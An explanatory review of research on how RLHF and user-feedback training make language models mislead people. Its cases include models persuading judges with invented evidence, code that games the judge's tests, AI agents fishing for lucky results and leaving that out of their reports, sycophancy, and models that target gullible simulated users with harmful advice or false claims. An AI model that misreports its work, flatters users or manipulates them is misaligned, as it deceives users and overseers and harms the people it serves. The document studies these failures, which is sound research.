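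Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one case it invented quotations full of statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that people found hard to follow, so they relied on running a few tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test a judge tried.

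Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to build on this work. When the researchers reran the reading experiment, their trained models chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then checked the original code and found two faults.

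The code gave the policy only the opening of each story, less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and his co-authors had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to settle the answer. The reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without any of the story. Because the policy usually lacked the information to determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could teach the policy little except how to sound convincing.

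They then repaired the setting that used the general reward model. They gave both networks the full story, which required a newer language model that could handle longer text, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also tested both networks without the full story while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing text alone caused that pattern. The newer model or the changed instructions must have mattered too.

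Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. They argued that real evaluators don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and that a reward model without access to the article represents these evaluators. They added that popular training software often cuts text short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept this. They still describe the result as unintended, though they allow that intention is a matter of degree.

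This is a fair defence of giving a reward model limited information, but a weak defence of the experiment as a test of ordinary RLHF. Even the hurried judges in the study could consult the passage, whereas the reward model standing in for them could not. Although an appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, the paper presents the whole procedure as standard. Shortening the policy's own text, which made most of the questions impossible to answer honestly, is harder to defend because it has nothing to do with the limits of evaluators.

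Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and used no human judges, so their re-analysis measured whether the model was right, not whether people could tell. The repaired model still failed on 28% of questions, and nobody has checked whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. The researchers did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code for that setting cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). This may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

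The judges' mistakes were real, so the experiment still shows that training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. The reading task was an extreme case, however, because sounding right was far easier than being right. Its result is poor evidence of how often this happens when the model can do the task and the reward model has the relevant facts. The programming result is better evidence, since the model received most of the problems in full, but it comes from ten judges and a reward based on only two tests. Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument, and note that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

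The remedy also depends on which part of the setup is at fault. If the reward model lacks information, developers can supply it, as Chandna and colleagues did. If people can't check the work even with all the information, they need more time, more expertise, or AI tools that help them find mistakes.

### Overstated results in 2026

Much more capable models also misrepresent their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a new way to train language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

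Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true mean. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

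The write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye point out that this wasn't directly untrue. But a reader would have got the wrong impression, much like the evaluator with the empty log. The researchers had to check every result themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already detected more cheating by Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

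Neither finding shows that training on human approval caused the behaviour. A model could also learn to repeat runs until one scores well by chance if it were trained on an automatic check whose scores no person looked at. Owen and Bye leave open whether the two models were cheating, confused or incoherent. To test whether approval caused the behaviour, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same tasks, vary only how much the evaluators could see, and compare what each copy leaves out of its reports.

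## How a small preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Even an evaluator who can see everything may reward a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy means affirming what a user believes or has done when accuracy or sound judgement calls for disagreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that it probably can. A sycophantic reply agrees, while a correcting reply says that it can't and explains what happens to unused muscle.

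A polite reply can call a user's mistake an easy one to make and still correct it. It becomes sycophantic only when the correction disappears or gets so faint that the user could miss it. A model that gives the wrong answer even when the user offers no opinion doesn't know the right one. To distinguish this ignorance from sycophancy, researchers ask the same question with and without the opinion and check whether the answer changes.

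A model should sometimes change its answer, for example when the user points out a real mistake in a calculation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, use a test that distinguishes "regressive" changes, in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, from "progressive" ones, in which it abandons a wrong answer. They count only the regressive changes as sycophancy. A progressive change can still come from a bad habit, since a model that gives in to every objection will sometimes end up with the correct answer.

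### What raters preferred in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

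To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and used GPT-4 to label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict the rater's choice from these labels. The regression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum of the labels in place of the difference in scores. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

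Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful replies, other things being equal. The regression doesn't show how often the user's views were wrong, so some of this preference for agreement may have been justified.

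A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher almost half the time on the hardest ones. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up.

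Training on these preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased, and it repeated more of the users' mistakes about poets. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, those mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

### How training amplifies the preference

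Shapira and colleagues explain how one reward model can push in both directions. They start from the standard RLHF objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. Suppose a developer could set the probability of every reply by hand. She would move probability towards replies that earn more than they cost, and each move would raise the cost of the replies that gained. She would stop when reward minus cost was the same for every reply, which happens when

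$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here k is the optimisation pressure, and Z(x) is the average of the exponential under the starting policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. The paper writes k as β, but this is the inverse of the usual β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, so a coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10.

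Now let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The theorem gives the change in the share of agreeing replies:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(A,\; e^{k\, r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing replies have a larger average weight than correcting ones. Agreement therefore grows exactly when it is positively correlated with reward in this sense.

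Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters who see one agreeing and one correcting reply prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. For simplicity, all agreeing replies have the same reward, and so do all correcting ones. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

At pressure k, an agreeing reply has 1.5<sup>k</sup> times the weight of a correcting one. The odds of agreement were 3 to 7 at the start, so they become 3 × 1.5<sup>k</sup> to 7:

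| Optimisation pressure | Agreement, starting at 30% | Agreement, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 39.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 36.8% |

The raters prefer agreement 60–40 in every row, yet at a pressure of 10 the model almost always agrees. Even a 56–44 preference, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, would raise agreement from 30% to 83% at that pressure.

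How often the model agrees before training matters as much as the raters do. For a given pair of weights, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share of agreeing replies. This is 0.21 when p is 30% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify if the model has learned the answer well, and none if the model never agrees.

The formula describes the ideal end point of training. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and training only approximates the best policy, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular model will behave.

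### Why a majority is not enough

Agreement doesn't necessarily grow when most raters prefer it, because the reward also reflects how decisively replies win and lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 85% of agreeing replies win 60% of their comparisons with corrections. The other 15% are so bad, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous, that they win only one comparison in 400, which puts their reward about 6 points below a correction's. Agreeing replies still win 51% of these comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.55 points lower than the corrections'. Under very weak pressure, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the average reward, so it falls, from 30% to 29% at a pressure of 0.1.

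This protection weakens as training gets stronger. The terrible replies nearly disappear and the pleasant ones become much more common, so agreement rises to 35% at a pressure of 1.

A few excellent corrections can protect a model from sycophancy even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5% are so clear that they get 3. Raters then prefer agreement in 70% of mixed pairs. At an optimization pressure of 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, but at a pressure of 2 it drops to 13%, because each excellent correction then has about 55 times the weight of an agreeing reply. A developer who knows only how often raters prefer agreement can't tell whether training will make the model agree more or less often.

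### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each of a set of prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 sticking to the facts. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

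The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement and applied best-of-N selection, which samples N replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies, this result is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for what raters prefer. The researchers also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

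The 30–40% figure is rough. The instruction to support the user probably made replies warmer as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some of their prompts also make agreement appropriate, such as those where the user suggests the correct answer. Still, the reward favoured correction on most prompts, which may help explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy fall.

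Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to use feedback from written rules or AI judges, which might avoid the raters' bias. But an experiment at Meta suggests that AI judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

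Researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge instructed to favour 20 values, and other copies with a judge instructed to favour the opposite of each value. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The difference was 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, which is roughly the growth one would expect from the theory. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to produce the effect, and 20 values picked at random moved agreement in both directions.

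### How much comes from human preferences

The theorem doesn't establish how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from preference training. Yang and colleagues studied this in three small open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. They ran three tests on each model, for nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every case, the model had already reached at least 92% of its later score after the previous stage, fine-tuning on written examples.

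This is good evidence that raters aren't the only cause of sycophancy, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence that human preferences played no part, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also found that the preferred replies in all three models' comparison data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

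Different sycophantic behaviours may also originate at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of models from five families. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model, trained only to continue text, gave the claim some weight, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Dropping an answer after the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every model with further training.

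The two studies report different results for base models. Yang and colleagues found regressive rates of 59–78%, but they used written answers and increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection. A model that rarely changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may well do so when shown an invented citation.

Human comparisons do favour agreement, though not uniformly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets and subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

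| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. It could still do harm, because a model could learn from those cases that agreement is rewarded whether or not the user is right.

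A rater may choose an agreeing reply because it seems kind to the user, or because she shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes are an important cause, models trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters. Nobody has tested this directly. The high figure for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies in their own conversations, fits the conjecture, but the overall figure is higher in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the replies. A fair test would have prompt writers and strangers rate the same replies, then train a model on each set of ratings.

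### A penalty for agreement

Developers who can't remove the preference from their data can correct for it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest change to RLHF that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply to such a belief, which multiplies that reply's weight by e<sup>−kλ</sup>. If m₁ is the average weight of agreeing replies before the penalty and m₀ that of correcting ones, agreement stays where it started when

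$$e^{-k\lambda}\, m_1 = m_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the example that began at 30%, m₁/m₀ is 1.5<sup>k</sup>, so the penalty is ln 1.5, or 0.405, at any pressure, which exactly cancels the reward gap.

Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the penalised one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. Training still favours better-written corrections over worse ones, for example. But the penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, so the model still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all false beliefs, which will be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

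The penalty depends on a detector that can tell when a reply agrees with a false belief. Such agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a reply can endorse a belief by leaving out the evidence against it. Suppose the detector in the example misses a fifth of the agreeing replies. These start at 6% of all replies and escape the penalty, so their weight still grows by a factor of 1.5<sup>k</sup>. Total agreement then reaches 50% at a pressure of 5 and 84% at a pressure of 10, and the detector misses most of it.

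Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement and used an AI grader to judge whether each reply endorsed something it should have challenged. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of a sample. Rates of inappropriate agreement varied widely between models, from 0.18% to 47.88%.

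The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%). Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The people in the profiles were invented, but many assistants now keep similar notes about real users.

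Real conversations give a different picture, because most of them aren't designed to elicit sycophancy. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes the results on a programming blog: 9% of the conversations included sycophantic behaviour, rising to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The classifier checked things such as whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise matched an idea's merit. These are hard to judge when the subject is someone's faith or marriage, and Claude had usually heard only one side of the story.

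Reducing sycophancy can also go too far. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage the user more than the facts warrant. A developer who measured only agreement would have missed the increase in these replies.

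## Training on the approval of users

Unlike paid raters, who judge replies to other people's questions, users judge replies to their own. They do this by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, asking for another answer, or carrying on with the conversation. This feedback is valuable to companies because it costs them almost nothing, arrives in huge quantities, and comes from the people the product is meant to serve. Users also know things that raters have to guess, such as what they meant by the question and whether the code runs.

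Users have a stake in the answers they rate. Someone who asks whether he was right to shout at his sister would probably like to hear that he was, while a stranger reading the same exchange has little reason to care. Users also tend to judge advice before they see its consequences. If the assistant drafts an angry message to the sister, the user can click thumbs-up before she has read it. The conversation may also change what he approves of, because a reply that makes him more confident he was right makes him more likely to approve of the next reply that agrees.

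### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

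A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can be enough to make agreeing with the user score higher than correcting them. Suppose the primary signal scores a correcting reply 0.5 points above an agreeing one, while the user signal scores the agreeing reply 1 point higher (these numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none). If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the user signal has the rest, the correcting reply scores 0.2 points higher overall. If the primary signal's share drops to 60%, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 points higher, and training then amplifies that advantage.

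Before the launch, OpenAI's test results were mostly good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their clicks and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

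The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same clicks as the training. If people click in favour of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both the training and the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

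Users helped expose the sycophancy in GPT‑4o that their clicks had probably helped cause. A click usually records a reaction to a single reply, whereas someone who complains can describe a pattern noticed over several days. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who spoke up and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed to the fault. OpenAI did change its launch process, saying it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good.

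### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A more worrying possibility is that training on clicks produces a model that behaves badly only with the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with language models playing the users, because it would have been costly and perhaps unethical to try it on real people. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and built four settings:

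| Setting | What happens | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards support | Encourage him, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Say the booking succeeded, or talk him out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that he is likelier to try it |
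| Politics | The user's question reveals his opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate one reply at a time, so their feedback doesn't provide the comparisons between replies that a Bradley-Terry model needs. The researchers instead used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes the model more likely to produce replies marked good and less likely to produce replies marked bad. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers turned especially high and low ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, then trained the model on them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

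At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This is plausible in the booking setting, where users can't see that the tool failed, but much less plausible in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with different proportions of gameable users. When only 2% were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

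Some invented numbers show why training would favour this. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of sound replies and 10% of harmful ones, while gameable users approve of 20% of sound replies and 90% of harmful ones:

| Model's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
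| Harmful advice for gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy wins, but it raises overall approval by just 1.4 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the average would see a modest improvement.

To target people, a model must be able to recognise them. In the experiment, each conversation began with background about the user, and gameable users were described with traits such as being gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint about gullibility but left other differences in place. Raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and an assistant with a memory may keep that information for the next conversation.

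Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added ordinary safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. Even without the safety data, the tests often failed to detect the harm. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

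The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed these replies, so training continued to reward them. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

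Reading the model's reasoning would not have settled the matter either, because when the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These results show what training can do with a certain kind of feedback, but not how often people give it. The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward harm, and they concede that their advice setting is unrealistic because users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience. They reply that a small minority of such users is enough for training to have this effect. That is fair if the minority is also easy to recognise, as it was here. Real people don't come with a list of character traits, so a model might need many more examples to pick out the vulnerable ones.

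### What agreement does to the person who rates it

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. The *Science* version (2026), published under the same title, added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writers in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in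 a park without bins. The top-voted human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the writer, so the human rate of zero, compared with the 51% figure, doesn't mean that people would never side with these writers. For the other prompts, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which left out most replies to general requests for advice.

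In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The table shows how the group that met agreement differed from the group that met criticism, with the first two rows in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

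| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they felt they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the agreeing model more, by 6–9%. They often described it as objective or fair.

The third experiment repeated the imagined disputes with 801 people, some of whom were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, yet it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Telling users that they are talking to a machine therefore seems unlikely to protect them.

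These results are a problem for anyone who trains models on user approval, because people gave higher ratings to the reply that left them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise.

The study's main weakness is that no group received a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from agreement making them less so. Cheng and colleagues say they found neutral replies hard to use because people often read them as approval. The ratings also show only that people prefer support to being told they behaved badly. Many might be just as happy with a tactful reply that explained how the other person saw things.

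In the second experiment, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some may have been right to feel justified. The experiments also measured only what people in the United States intended to do, a few minutes later, and did not track who actually apologised.

### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary use. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for what they call disempowerment potential. This is the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call it potential because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

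Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed that a user was the target of a surveillance plot or had a divine identity. At this rate, the researchers point out, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

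In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of risk.

The pattern changed when a transcript contained signs of actual harm. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values got fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Some, for example, sent a message that Claude had drafted for them, then came back and said it hadn't sounded like them. But approval was still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, since people who believe something false have no reason to mark down the reply that convinced them.

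These findings don't prove that the risky replies caused the higher ratings. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who come for reassurance may rate any reply highly. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful replies. The pattern appeared in every subject area, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it, but other differences between users might. To find the cause, a company would have to assign different styles of reply at random and compare the ratings.

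Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reproduce users' apparent preference for disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best. Giving it more replies to choose from made little difference to how often it picked a disempowering one. The reward model didn't favour these replies as strongly as the users' clicks might suggest, but it didn't guard against them either. The result is rough, because the AI grader sometimes rated apparently similar replies differently.

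### When a system changes the preferences it is judged by

A user who regrets sending a message can see that his thumbs-up was a mistake, but the problem is harder when he never regrets it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. Alice would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request, so it is unclear whether her earlier or later approval should count.

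Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the standard of judgement stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change. They write θ<sub>t</sub> for the person's state of mind at step t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and allow the system's actions to alter it. A system that collects approval as it goes along is then trained to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

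where R is the person's rating, in her state of mind at that moment, of the system's action a<sub>t</sub> in situation s<sub>t</sub>. H is the horizon, the number of steps that training takes into account.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Doing nothing earns 0, while showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert him. They also prove a more general result for a simple case in which the person can change only once. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the original one ever could, a system with a long enough horizon always does best by changing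 the person.

This suggests keeping the horizon short, which does help. Bob is safe when the system is trained on single steps, because it can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps and has no time to recover the approval it loses at the start.

Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click right away, and the user loses trust later. A longer horizon is better here because it lets training count that loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Bob's safety also depends on him rating the conspiracy theory by the views he held before he saw it. If he rates it afterwards, the system gets +100 within a single step. Chat assistants have the same problem, because people rate a reply after reading it.

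In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, all the harmful behaviours emerged with conversations of only one or two replies. They tried horizons of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that this is weak evidence about what would happen with better training methods. Short horizons therefore limit influence that builds slowly, but do much less to limit the influence of a single persuasive reply.

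Another approach is to change whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities and found a flaw in each. For example, if a system judges everything by the person's original preferences and Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will act to keep him one even when he begins to have doubts. Such a system can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and the system would push him into poetry and keep him there.

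The most cautious option allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system may do nothing. The rule would also exclude much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change them.

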